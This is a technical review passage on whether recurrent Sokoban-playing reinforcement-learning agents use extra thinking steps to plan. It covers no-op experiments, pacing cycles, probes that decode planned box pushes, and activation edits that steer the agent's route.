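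So a network can become very good at Sokoban without repeating any layer within a step. DRC(9,1) still applies the same weights again at each new step, and a pause adds more of these steps. Its extra layers also give it more parameters, which may account for some of its lead. The no-op comparison that Guez and colleagues published covers DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1) and the LSTM, but not DRC(9,1). If a deeper network finishes more of its work in the first step, it might gain less from a pause even though it plays better.

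A more recent experiment suggests this is plausible. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares two-layer and four-layer recurrent Sokoban networks, which differ in design from DRC. The four-layer network has more complete plans at first, but the two-layer network catches up over the next few environment steps, soon enough to preserve its performance. Computation within a step and computation across steps seem partly interchangeable, so the size of the gain from extra thinking time depends on how much a network can compute before its first move.

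Explicit search still did better on the hardest levels when it had enough time. DRC(9,1) solved 80% of the hard set in under 48 minutes of testing. Levin Tree Search, which Guez and colleagues guided with a DRC(1,1) policy, solved 94% in ten hours.

### More computation without a model

Weber and colleagues used a control that the no-op test lacks. They replaced I2A's model with a "copy model" that returns the current observation whatever the action. This agent had the same architecture, number of trainable parameters and amount of computation as the full I2A, but it no longer predicted anything. It did far worse in Sokoban, so the extra computation could not replace the predictions.

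In MiniPacman, a maze game with ghosts and food, the benefit of the environment model depended on the task. When the agent had to eat all the food, the standard model-free agent scored 192, the copy-model agent 919 and the full I2A 859. When it had to hunt ghosts, the scores were −35, 33 and 334. On the food task, a larger network with more computation was enough to produce the whole improvement without an environment model. The agents were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't measure the gain from extra thinking time, but it shows how much added computation can improve an agent without predicting anything.

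A DRC network has no separate model to replace, so an experimenter can't run the same control on it just by swapping out a component. The experimenter would first have to find where the network's activations represent the effects of moves, if they do so at all.

### A test set that favors memory

The choice of medium levels probably made the gain larger, though this is an inference from how Guez and colleagues filtered the levels, not one of their findings. A level entered the medium set only if a DRC(1,1) policy that lost its memory at every step failed on it ten times. That policy had to choose each move from the current board alone, with a single pass through one ConvLSTM layer. The medium set is therefore likely to include an unusually large share of levels where it helps to carry a computation from one step to the next, and a pause gives an agent more time to continue that computation.

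The filter cannot create a gain, because the agents play the same levels with and without no-ops. But it can make a small effect look more important than it is. At most about 5% of unfiltered levels would qualify as medium, so a gain of 5 percentage points on those levels raises the success rate on the unfiltered set by at most about 0.25 points, unless no-ops also help on the other levels. They could help only slightly there, since DRC(3,3) already solves 99% of unfiltered levels.

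The same bias may affect comparisons with networks that have no memory. After 2 billion training steps, Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet was 1.4 percentage points behind their DRC(3,3) on unfiltered levels (97.9% against 99.3%), but 17.2 points behind on medium ones (59.4% against 76.6%). Harder levels of any kind would probably widen the gap, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the filter. Choosing levels by the number of positions a search program examines before solving them would give a hard test set without selecting directly for the benefits of memory.

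## Which Sokoban levels benefit from extra time

The no-op experiment reported only an average gain, about 5% over thousands of levels. To find out which levels account for a gain like this, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 2 billion steps and compared its play on the same levels with and without a pause. Most of their results concern the medium validation levels.

### Gains and losses

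In *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), six thinking steps let the network solve an extra 4.7% of levels. The gain shrank slightly as the number of steps rose to 16, which the paper describes as a plateau or slight decline. A later study of the same network by Taufeeque and colleagues reports the same 4.7% for an agent that receives the first observation ten times. Both figures can be right if the curve is nearly flat between six and ten steps.

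The 4.7% is in percentage points, which we can check from a breakdown of the levels by outcome:

| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| Newly failed | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, faster after the pause | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, equally fast | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, slower after the pause | 5.26% |
| Failed both times, same or higher score after the pause | 15.14% |
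| Failed both times, lower score after the pause | 1.36% |

Adding up the levels the network solved gives S(0) = 76.63% without a pause and S(6) = 81.27% with six thinking steps. G(6) is therefore 4.64 percentage points, close to the reported 4.7. A relative increase of 4.7% would be only 3.6 points.

For every three levels that the network solved only with the pause, it failed about one that it would otherwise have solved. On some levels, the network may be so close to the threshold between success and failure that any change in its memory changes the result. It would then have solved some of the new levels by luck too, but lucky and unlucky changes should roughly cancel, so the net gain is a more reliable figure than the 6.87%.

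The success rate also leaves out much of the pause's effect. Of the levels the network solved both with and without the pause, it solved about a quarter faster after the pause and 7% more slowly. G(k) counts none of these changes. Part of the speedup may just come from skipping the loops the agent otherwise walks before its first push.

### The gain during training

Taufeeque and colleagues also measured the gain (success with eight thinking steps minus success with none) at different points in training. Most of it appeared within the first 70 million steps, or 3.5% of the training run. After that, it kept growing on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. Meanwhile, the network became much better at medium levels without thinking steps, solving 47.9% of them after 100 million training steps, 70.4% after a billion and 76.6% at the end.

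A small gain from extra time can mean either that a network plans little or that it plans quickly. On medium levels, the gain shrank as the network became better at them. The network may have come to plan less on these levels. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it learned better heuristics for them, perhaps including rules about when to grab a nearby reward and when to wait. But the gain would also shrink if the network had learned to plan faster, because it would have less use for a pause.

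Fewer failures could also explain why the gain from a pause shrank during training. At the end of training, the network failed 23.4% of medium levels without a pause, and six thinking steps recovered a net fifth of those, or about 5 points. After 100 million training steps, it failed 52.1%. If a pause had recovered a fifth of those failures too, the gain would have been about 10 points. The gain could therefore have halved without any change in how often a pause turned a failure into a success.

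So the decline is weak evidence about whether the network began to plan less. Dividing the gain by the failure rate would remove the effect of having fewer failures to fix, but it would not distinguish better heuristics from faster planning.

### Solution length and search effort

To find the shortest solution to each level, Taufeeque and colleagues used A*, a classical search algorithm. A* keeps a list of board positions it has reached and repeatedly expands the most promising one, which means generating every position one move away from it. It picks the position n with the lowest value of

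f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves made so far and h(n) is an estimate of how many remain. Their estimate adds up the distance from each box to its nearest target, counted in horizontal and vertical squares. Solving one level took between a few seconds and 15 minutes on a single processor.

When the levels were grouped by the smallest number of thinking steps with which the network solved them, levels that needed more steps had longer optimal solutions on average.

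This way of grouping could produce such a trend even if extra time did nothing. For example, a network might solve each of 1,000 easy levels with probability 0.9 on every run, and each of 1,000 hard levels with probability 0.3, regardless of how long it pauses. On average, the first run would solve 900 easy and 300 hard levels, and the next run would solve 90 easy and 210 hard levels from those left over. Hard levels would then make up 25% of the first group and 70% of the second. The real network's results do seem to vary by chance between runs to some extent, because it failed some levels with the pause that it had solved without it.

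Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the number of thinking steps a level needed with the number of positions A* expanded to solve it. They report no correlation in their main text and a weak one in the plot's caption. If the network examined positions one after another as A* does, it should need more time on levels where A* examines more positions, so the result is evidence against that kind of search.

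It is much weaker evidence against planning in general. The number of positions A* expands depends heavily on the estimate h. When two boxes have the same nearest target, for example, h is too low, and A* may expand many positions that it could skip with a better estimate. The DRC network also updates every square of the board at once, so considering many paths doesn't necessarily take longer than considering a few. Long paths are more likely to need extra time, because the network's filters reach only one square further with each update.

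If the trend with solution length is real, the two results together are what we'd expect if the network builds paths across the board square by square, or if information simply needs time to spread. They fit less well with a switch to a better stored policy, because there is no obvious reason for such a switch to take longer on levels with longer solutions.

### Boxes placed too early

Extra time helped disproportionately on levels where the agent is prone to putting a box on a target too early. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed without any. In the failed attempts, the first box reached its target about four steps earlier on average than in the successful ones, and the next two boxes were also early. Across all levels, the thinking steps barely changed these times.

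The rewards help explain why an agent would learn to be greedy. In this version of the game, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, and training discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step. The 10 points for completing a level are worth about 4 points (10 × 0.97^30) when the end is 30 steps away, and only 1.6 points when it is 60 steps away. With an even chance of finishing a level that ends 60 steps away, an agent would value the bonus at 0.8 points, less than the 1 point it gets for putting a box on a target now.

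Taufeeque and colleagues accept that in some levels the pause only delays a fatal move. But even without a pause, the agent took more than six steps on average to push the first box onto a target. They argue that in many levels it would not have placed a box during the six-step pause anyway, so the extra time must have helped it find a better solution.

This argument has a gap, because the agent can make a level unsolvable with its first push, several steps before a box reaches a target. The average can also be above six even if the first box arrives sooner in many levels. A better test would use a solver to find the move that made each level unsolvable, then count how many of these moves fell within the first six steps.

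Another problem with comparing failed and successful attempts is that early placement might be typical of failures whatever their cause. The 2.23% of levels that the network solved without a pause but failed with one could serve as a control. If the network also placed the first box too early in those failures, early placement would be a poor sign that it had lacked time. If it didn't, the case that extra time makes the network less greedy would be stronger.

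Taufeeque and colleagues also report that the fourth box reached its target sooner after the pause, and take this as a sign that the agent accepted early delays for a better result. The comparison is hard to interpret because no attempt without a pause ended with all four boxes on targets.

### Three example levels

Taufeeque and colleagues describe three medium levels in which six thinking steps had different effects. They label the boxes A to D in the order the best solution places them, and label their targets a to d.

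In one level, the agent succeeded only when given extra thinking time. Without it, the agent first pushed box C one square to the right. Then, while trying to move box A to its target, it cut box B off from target b, which made the level unsolvable. After six thinking steps, the agent placed A first, which left enough room to bring B and C to their targets.

In another level, the pause helped the agent solve the puzzle faster. Without it, the agent walked back and forth between a few squares several times before pushing any boxes. After the pause, it went straight to box A.

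In the remaining level, the pause made the solution slower. Without the pause, the agent pushed C part of the way, placed A and B, and then placed C and D on the way back down. With it, the agent placed B first and had to go back for A before moving on to C and D.

In the rescued level, the pause changed the order in which the agent dealt with the boxes. The push that blocked B came after the first push, so it is hard to explain the rescue as the pause merely postponing a fatal first push. A planner could make this change, but so could a network that had switched to a different stored way of playing.

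The slower solution suggests that, if the network was planning, it was not looking for the shortest solution. A search that kept the shortest plan would not replace a plan with a longer one, but a process that settles on the first complete plan it finds easily could. The table shows that the pause led to slower solutions on 5.26% of all levels, so this was not an isolated case.

### Extra time in a smaller network

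Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the analysis with DRC(1,1), which has 0.99 million parameters. It also gained from thinking steps, confirming the 2019 result. In the levels it solved, these steps again made it place the first three boxes later and the fourth sooner.

But the levels it first solved with more thinking steps did not have longer optimal solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to a limited capacity for planning. The result also makes it less likely that grouping the levels alone produced the trend in DRC(3,3), since the same grouping should have had a similar effect here.

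DRC(1,1) needs more steps to carry information across the board. If the pause helped only by giving information time to travel, the link between thinking steps and solution length should be at least as clear in this network. It is less clear, which also counts somewhat against the spread of information as the main explanation. The evidence is limited, though, because training was unstable for DRC(1,1) and its learning curve did not match the one Guez and colleagues published.

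Both networks gained from extra time, so an experimenter would have to know which levels each one gained on to see this difference.

### Larger levels

DRC(3,3) can normally play only on 10×10 boards, because its final layers require input of that size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a simple rule that reads the next action from the recurrent layers and matched the original network's choice 83% of the time. This let them test the network on levels from a public collection by Borgar Þorsteinsson, many of them larger or with more than four boxes. They allowed 1,000 steps per level and tried from 2 to 128 thinking steps, doubling each time.

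They report that two to four thinking steps helped on most sets of levels and that more steps brought no further benefit, with one exception. Their results for individual sets are more mixed. Of the 23 sets, 11 improved with extra thinking steps. Six of these did best with two or four steps, three with 16, one with 64 and one with 128. Each improvement was one to five levels, and some were probably luck, since the figures show the best result from several settings.

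Of the 480 levels larger than 10×10 in both dimensions, the network solved 59 without extra thinking steps. With the best number of thinking steps chosen separately for each set of levels, it solved only 67.

The exception was a level from the XSokoban set, which the network solved only after 128 thinking steps. That is longer than any full episode it had played in training, and it adds 1,152 layer updates, far more than it takes for information to cross the board. The network may have kept improving a plan all that time, or its activations may have drifted until they happened to produce a plan that worked. We can't tell which from a single success at the longest setting. On another large level, the network succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more.

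Taufeeque and colleagues also built zig-zag levels, in which the agent must push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The network solved these levels up to 15×15, with five lanes. It failed on every larger one, where it pushed boxes through some lanes but could not find the rest of the route.

Later work by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests that lack of time was not the problem. They found that the activations representing a planned path fade as the path gets longer, probably because the network had trained only on small boards. In a 40×40 level of a different design, the plan still reached no further than 10 to 15 squares after 50 steps. When they multiplied the weights that update the network's hidden state by 1.2, the network solved that level and zig-zag levels up to 25×25.

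So an agent may gain nothing from extra time because its plans fade before they are complete. The original network had a method for solving the larger zig-zag levels, which worked after a small change to the network's weights. An experimenter who tested the original network only on those levels could easily have concluded that it had no such method.

When the researchers presented their work online, a reader asked what would happen if they lengthened a corridor in one of the levels, which would add moves but no new decisions. Garriga-Alonso, in *All of Adrià Garriga-alonso's Comments + Replies*, offered to run the test and posted the layout of the level. The zig-zag levels are a similar test, since larger versions have more and longer lanes. The network's failure on the larger ones suggests that it doesn't treat a long corridor as a single step in its plan.

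### Planning or a deeper reading of the board

Another reader asked for evidence that the network used the extra time for planning or search. The network might instead use it to extract more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network without memory would.

By construction, six thinking steps add 54 layer updates, so a DRC(3,3) that pauses is equivalent to a much deeper network that reuses its weights. The disagreement is about whether the network uses those updates to compute where moves would lead or only to represent the current position in more detail.

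Garriga-Alonso wrote in the same discussion that the network "seems to be planning", but he was replying to a different comment. Taufeeque and colleagues come closest to answering the objection in the paper, where they consider whether the network might use a heuristic that takes several steps to compute because each square at first receives information from only a small part of the board. They give two reasons to doubt this. The pool-and-inject shortcut lets information travel quickly, and the ResNet plays worse although each of its squares receives information from much more of the board in a single pass. They call this weak evidence and say they cannot rule out multi-step heuristics.

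That caution seems right because the shortcut leaves out where a feature is and the ResNet differs from the DRC network in many other ways.

The results on individual levels do not settle the question either. Suppose the network needs several passes to recognize that a target lies in the only corridor leading to the other targets. A learned rule against filling such targets early would then be enough to make it hold back the first box. The agent would benefit from the extra time, mostly on levels where greedy moves lead to failure, without predicting the result of any push.

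## Sokoban agents that pace before they push

The DRC(3,3) network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained sometimes delays even when it isn't forced to wait. The agent walks around a few squares, returns to where it began, and only then starts to push boxes. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, called this pacing and suggested that it gives the network time to find a plan. Long runs of forced thinking steps were rare in training, so a gain from them could be an artifact of the experiment. Pacing happens on ordinary levels and lowers the agent's reward, so if the network benefits from it, the gain from extra thinking time is not just an artifact.

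### A walk that moves no boxes

One example is the level from the previous section that the network solved faster after six thinking steps. The discussion under an announcement by FAR AI, the organization that did the research, includes a map of it. Here # is a wall, $ a box, . a target and @ the player (two more rows of wall at the top are left out):

```
##########
#######  #
######## #
#   ###.@#
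#   $ $$ #
#. #.$   #
#     . ##
##########
```

Without the thinking steps, the agent walked down, up, down, up and down again before its first push. From that push onward, it played exactly the same solution as it did with them.

The order of pushes matters in this level. The nearest reward is four moves away: down, down, left, and then up, which pushes a box onto the target beside the starting square. But if the agent takes that reward first, the level requires at least 16 pushes in total, because another box then has to go around the left side of the board to reach the target at the bottom. A better order requires ten pushes. An agent could gain by working out the order before it pushes anything, although one example can't show that the network was doing so.

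A four-step walk also incurs 0.4 points in step penalties, and discounting over those steps lowers the present value of every later reward by about 11%. Training should tend to remove such walks unless they bring some benefit.

Pacing may help by giving the agent more computation, since four steps of walking give DRC(3,3) as many layer updates as four thinking steps would. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* gives some evidence that such networks carry unfinished work from one step to the next. In its experiments, recurrent Sokoban networks stopped improving beyond two to four layers, while networks without memory were still improving at 16 layers when they had a large computing budget. Useful walking provides the same updates as pacing, so the agent would need to pace only when it would otherwise reach a box before its plan was ready.

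The loop has other possible explanations. The network may be switching between two equally good routes. The agent may have made a poor move and then corrected it. Or it may have already made the level unsolvable and be wandering because it has little left to gain.

### When cycles occur

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded every cycle on medium validation levels and merged overlapping ones, leaving 13,702. That is about one cycle for every four levels if they ran all 50,000 in the set. A cycle is any run of steps that starts and ends in the same state, so the count could include accidental loops as well as deliberate pacing.

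Most cycles began within the first five steps of an episode. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3, so a minority began much later.

Most cycles are unlikely to come from unsolvable levels, because they tend to start early, when the agent has usually had little time to make a mistake it can't undo. Some later cycles probably do, since the network walks in cycles until the time limit once it has made a level unsolvable. But the early timing doesn't rule out accidents or indecision, which may also be more common while the network's memory is still nearly blank.

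### The plan at the start of a cycle

If the agent paces because its plan is unfinished, the plan should be worse when a cycle begins than at other times. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe that reads planned box moves from the network's activations. They scored the probe's predictions with F1, which is 100% when the probe predicts all the box moves the agent later makes and no others. Because plans change a lot over an episode, the researchers compared each cycle step with a step outside any cycle at the same timestep of a randomly chosen episode.

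| Measure | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start of the cycle or at the matched step, hard levels | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Improvement in F1 per step, hard levels | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step, hard levels | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |
| Improvement in F1 per step, medium levels | 1.40 points | 0.84 points |

The 17-point difference in the first row is the most useful result. We'd expect it if the agent paces when its plan is unfinished, and it is evidence against loops occurring at random. However, the pairs are matched by time but not by level difficulty. Harder levels might both give the network worse plans and make it wander more, even if the wandering doesn't help. Comparing steps from equally hard levels would help separate these possibilities.

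The plan may improve faster in cycles only because it starts out worse, at 51.1% rather than 68.1%, and so has more room to improve. Each step closed about 2.0% of the remaining distance to a perfect score in cycles (0.96 out of 48.9 points) and about 1.9% outside them (0.60 out of 31.9), so the network may be improving its plan at its usual rate. That would still be compatible with pacing, which only requires the agent to delay while the plan improves.

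The growth in plan length has a similar problem. Outside cycles, the agent sometimes pushes a box along its planned path, which usually shortens the remaining plan by a square. No box moves during cycles, so the plan can grow without pushes shortening it.

The improvements inside and outside cycles also overlapped somewhat. Taufeeque and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the cycles are accidental.

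### Replacing the walk with thinking steps

A cycle ends where it began, so an experimenter can replace it with the same number of thinking steps and end up with the same board position. If the agent paces only to gain computation, the thinking steps should work just as well.

The researchers tried this in two ways. They gave the network six thinking steps before its first move and counted the cycles in its first five moves. They also let episodes run normally until the agent was about to start a cycle of N steps, then made it take N thinking steps.

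| Where the thinking steps came | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | Early cycles that disappeared | About 75% |
| In place of a cycle | Cases where no cycle began on the next step | 86.74% |
| In place of a cycle | Cases where no cycle began within the next N steps | 82.39% |
| In place of a cycle | Levels where the agent then followed the same path as after its own cycle, for at least 30 steps | At least 60% |

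In their 2024 summary, Taufeeque and colleagues report that 82.39% of cycles "disappeared" and say this confirms that the network uses the cycles to form a plan. The appendix by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues gives the narrower meaning in the table. For a four-step cycle, the figure covers only the four steps after the replacement, so the agent could still start a cycle on the fifth.

The 60% figure is lower but more informative, because it measures what the agent went on to do. Thirty steps is the median solution length on the unfiltered training levels, so in many of these cases the agent probably played most of the level the same way. It apparently gained nothing from walking that it would not have gained from waiting.

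These results make it unlikely that most cycles come from the agent wandering in levels it has already lost. A pause can't make a lost level solvable, so the agent should keep wandering afterward. Indecision is harder to rule out, because extra updates could also help the agent choose between two routes.

The matching paths also don't prove that the network needed the extra computation. If the agent already had a complete plan and walked in a loop by accident, it might follow the same plan after a pause. A useful control would prevent the loop without giving the network extra time, by forcing the agent to take its best move that doesn't begin a cycle. If pacing helps, the agent should then solve fewer levels.

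The smaller DRC(1,1) network also walks in cycles at the start of levels, and extra thinking steps removed about 60% of them. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that more of its cycles are accidental. But each thinking step gives this network only one layer update, compared with nine for DRC(3,3), so some of the remaining cycles may occur because the added steps were too few to finish the plan.

### A cheaper way to wait

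The original network had no action for standing still. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new DRC(3,3) networks with a no-op action for 800 million steps. Every move carried a penalty of 0.1 points. They trained three networks with each of four no-op penalties: 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.1 points.

If the agent walks in cycles to gain time, it should switch to standing still when that carries a smaller penalty. Accidental loops should not change this way. The researchers excluded cycles after the agent placed its last box, because an agent in a lost level would otherwise add cycle steps until time ran out.

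As the penalty for a no-op decreased, the agents used it more. The total number of cycle steps, including no-ops, stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. The agents were therefore replacing walking with standing still, as the pacing hypothesis predicts.

The network's total waiting time stayed the same when the penalty for waiting was halved. If the network could always make good use of more time, it should have waited longer. It may instead need only a limited amount of time, which would agree with the forced test, where the gain stopped growing after about six thinking steps.

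Differences in skill between the versions somewhat complicate the comparison. The versions solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels, which Taufeeque and colleagues describe as similar performance, but that 10-point range is about twice the gain from forced thinking steps. A weaker network may make more accidental loops, so a constant total could hide changes in why the agents delayed.

Even so, this is the best evidence that training favors the delay itself. The substitution tests show that a trained network does not need to walk around if it has time to think. The retrained networks learned a different way to wait when the rewards penalized it less.

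### Indecision and repeated mistakes

Pacing does not always help the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues built a small level with one box next to its target and two equally good routes for the agent. The agent took three steps right, walked back to its starting square, and then took the left route. The detour added six steps and lowered its score by 0.6 points. When the researchers edited the network's activations at the first step to favor one route, the agent followed that route without turning back.

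The two routes were equally good, so more thinking could not have found a better one. The detour looks like indecision, and the edit probably worked by settling the choice. A few thinking steps might have settled it too, in which case a cycle like this would pass the substitution tests. It is unclear how many of the 13,702 cycles are of this kind. It would help to check whether the decoded plan was already complete when each cycle began, because an agent that is only choosing between routes may have nothing left to work out about the boxes.

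The agent can also repeat itself because its plan is wrong. In one level from the medium training set, it puts a box on a target, removes it, puts another box on the same target, and keeps going back and forth. This isn't pacing, because boxes move. It also shows that the network can repeat itself indefinitely without finding a solution, though Taufeeque and colleagues say such cases are rare.

They also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle. It reached an F1 of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that always answers yes. They conclude that the network probably doesn't represent whether it is in a cycle. The evidence is weak because the probe's training data left out the first five steps of every episode, when most cycles begin.

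A commenter on FAR AI's announcement suggested that pacing might be a learned response to confusion, which could explain the weak probe result. The network might have learned to make harmless moves whenever its plan is incomplete, without representing that it is in a loop or that it needs more time. Training could still have reinforced the habit because the extra moves left time for the plan to improve.

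### What pacing adds to the forced test

Together, the substitution tests and the retraining make it likely that training selected pacing because the extra steps improved the agent's results. The gain from forced thinking steps is therefore probably not caused by an unusual input, since the network also gives up some reward to get a similar delay on ordinary levels, where the board image changes with every move.

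Pacing does not show what the network does with the time, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward. Iterative refinement, the spread of information across the board or a switch to a better stored policy could each raise the reward by more than a few steps of walking reduce it. The low probe scores at the start of cycles suggest that the network uses the time to plan how to move the boxes, but only if it uses the information the probe reads.

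When an agent paces on its own, S(0) already includes the benefit of that time, so G(k) measures only what further forced time adds.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the forced gain on medium levels declined during training partly because the network became better at pacing when it needed extra time. Comparing cycles at different points in training would test this. If they are right, the cycles should have become more concentrated on levels where the network's first plan was poor as the gain fell.

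Another kind of Sokoban agent varies how much it computes at each step without making extra moves. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a network that applies the same block repeatedly within one step and stops when its action probabilities barely change from one loop to the next. The limit in training was 16 loops. In solved episodes, the average rose from about 6 loops with one push left to more than 10 with 19 left. In failed episodes, the number of loops had no clear relation to the number of pushes left.

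So this network, like the DRC network, tends to take more time early in a level, at least when it goes on to succeed. But its loops don't lower its reward, and a fixed rule determines when they stop. The pattern shows how long its choice of action takes to settle. The DRC network's pacing, by contrast, persisted in training even though every step lowered the reward.

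## What happens inside the Sokoban network during extra time

To learn what a DRC network does while it waits, researchers have to read its activations during the pause. Two groups, both including Garriga-Alonso, have done this and found a set of planned box pushes that grows and changes from tick to tick and later guides the agent. Planning is therefore the best available explanation for this network's gain from extra time. But neither group reports testing whether the gain disappears when the plan is kept from growing during a pause, and the second group has changed its mind more than once about whether the network searches.

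### Reading a plan with a probe

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) network for 250 million steps and looked in it for two pieces of information about each square of the board. One is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. The other is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. These values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode ended.

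A layer of the network stores 32 numbers for each square in its cells, which we can write as a vector g. For each of the five values k, the probe has 32 weights w_k and computes a score:

l_k = w_k · g

The probe then picks the value with the highest score. It has 160 weights and uses the same ones at every square. Because it processes each square separately, it can't trace a path across the board. If it correctly predicts "right" for an empty square far from any box, the network must already have brought the relevant information to that square.

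Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Probes that read the network's activations did far better than probes that read the board. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input helped the board probes a lot but barely helped the activation probes. The network therefore seems to store the push it plans for each square in that square's activations.

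A probe's accurate predictions alone are weak evidence of a plan. A network might only detect local patterns, such as a box with a clear run to a target on its right, and push the box right whenever the agent reaches it. A probe could use that pattern to predict the push many steps ahead, even if the network had never computed where the push would lead. The network might also encode the agent's likely route without ever using that information.

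Editing the activations helps tell these cases apart. Changing "right" to "down" at a square should change what the agent does there if the network acts on the information, and have no effect if it doesn't. A local pattern might also respond to an edit at its own square, so the most convincing result would be an edit at one square that makes the network revise the rest of the route.

### The plan during five thinking steps

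Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 extra ticks. The probes' macro F1 score, which gives the five possible values equal weight, rose during the pause for both pushes and player movements. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their network, where the chains of planned pushes leading away from the boxes also got longer.

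The F1 score measures how well the decoded plan matches what the agent later does, though Bush and colleagues treat it as a measure of the plan's quality. The score would also rise if the agent gradually settled on a bad plan. Because the rules of Sokoban are exact, a program could check after every tick whether the decoded pushes would solve the level. That would show whether the plan becomes better or only more settled. The agent solves more levels after a pause, which suggests that the plan improves at least some of the time.

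In one level that Bush and colleagues built, the network first planned to push a box down into a corridor and then along it to the nearest target. This route is short and its squares are empty, but it can't work because the box, once in the corridor, blocks the player's way to the square needed to push it sideways. Over the next few ticks, the network replaced this route with a longer one that works.

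To reject the route, the network had to detect that the player could not get behind the box, since no wall blocked the box's path. This looks like evaluating a plan by its consequences, although a learned rule about boxes in narrow corridors could produce the same change. Bush and colleagues picked the example to illustrate the behavior, so it doesn't show how often the network corrects itself this way.

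The network still formed plans in unusual levels, including ones with no player on the board and ones with extra boxes and targets. When a wall appeared across a planned route partway through an episode, the network found a way around it, and when a wall disappeared, the network used the new opening. A network that had only memorized routes would be unlikely to adapt like this.

### Plans and gains early in training

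If the gain from extra time comes from planning, a network should not benefit from a pause until it can represent plans. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes to decode its plans and counted how many more of 1,000 levels it solved when given five thinking steps. Probe accuracy correlated strongly with the number of additional levels solved, and the copies gained reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode the plans well.

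Such a correlation is easy to get, because almost anything a network learns in its first 50 million steps will correlate with everything else it learns in that period. The number of unfiltered levels it solved would probably have correlated with the gain too. The result would be stronger if, among copies or networks of equal skill, those with more readable plans gained more from a pause.

The relationship may also weaken later in training, since the gain on medium levels slowly declined in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained. If the plans stayed just as readable during that decline, the gain must also depend on something other than the quality of the plan representation.

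### Editing the plan

The weights of a probe also tell an experimenter how to change the plan. To make a square more "down" and less "up", Bush and colleagues added the probe's weight vector for "down" to the activations at that square:

g′ = g + w_k

They tested this on two kinds of handmade level, with 200 of each (25 designs, each in eight rotations and reflections). In the agent-route levels, the player can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. In the box-route levels, three boxes are next to their targets and the fourth can travel to its target by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short path.

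The edit marked the squares of the short path as "never" at every step. It also marked the start of the long path with the direction of its first move, until the agent made that move. Bush and colleagues counted the edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent-route levels, probe vectors | Agent-route levels, random vectors | Box-route levels, probe vectors | Box-route levels, random vectors |
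|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. These levels offer only two routes, so almost any disturbance that spoils the short one may send the agent along the other. Results also varied widely among the five sets of random vectors, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The box-route result for layer 1 is therefore fairly weak evidence, while the one for layer 3 is hard to explain as just the effect of a disturbance.

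The decoded plans are more informative than the success rates. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the edit marked only the start of the long route, and after four steps the network had filled in the rest of the plan. We would expect this if the network builds a route from connected moves, and it is hard to explain with a separate rule for each local pattern.

Taufeeque and colleagues set a stricter test. They edited the plan at ordinary moments in medium levels, where no second route was waiting, and tried to make the agent take a particular different action. Adding a fixed amount of the probe's vector made their agent move at random, so they looked for the smallest change that would raise the probe's score to a chosen level α. For activations h and probe weights p, this is

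h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

Suppose h = (1, 0), p = (3, 4) and α = 8. The current score h · p is 3, which is 5 below α, and ‖p‖² is 25. The edit adds 5/25 of p to h, giving h′ = (1.6, 0.8), whose score is 8. If the score were already 8 or more, the edit would change nothing.

Editing the planned box pushes produced the intended action 49.3% of the time on average. The best-case figure, which counts a position as a success if the agent could be steered to any of the alternative actions, was 82.5%. If the edits merely made the agent choose among the four moves at random, it would score 25% on average but 58% (1 − 0.75³) in the best case, because there are three alternatives to try in each position. The average of 49.3% is about twice the score expected from random moves, so it is better evidence that the network uses the plan.

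Editing the planned player movements worked in at most 20.7% of positions, which seems to conflict with the 90% to 99% that Bush and colleagues found in agent-route levels. Both results can be true if the network uses its plan for the player mainly when no push is due. During a push, the plan for the box determines where the player goes. In the agent-route levels, the edited part of the route was a walk with no boxes in the way.

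In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's planned route for the box for the first four steps. The agent followed the edited route until they stopped, then switched to a simpler one of its own. The network apparently keeps revising its plan as it plays, so a pause at the start only gives it more time to do so.

### How the network builds a path

Probes can detect a plan but don't reveal how the network makes it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning method from the weights of the same DRC(3,3) network that had shown the 4.7-point gain.

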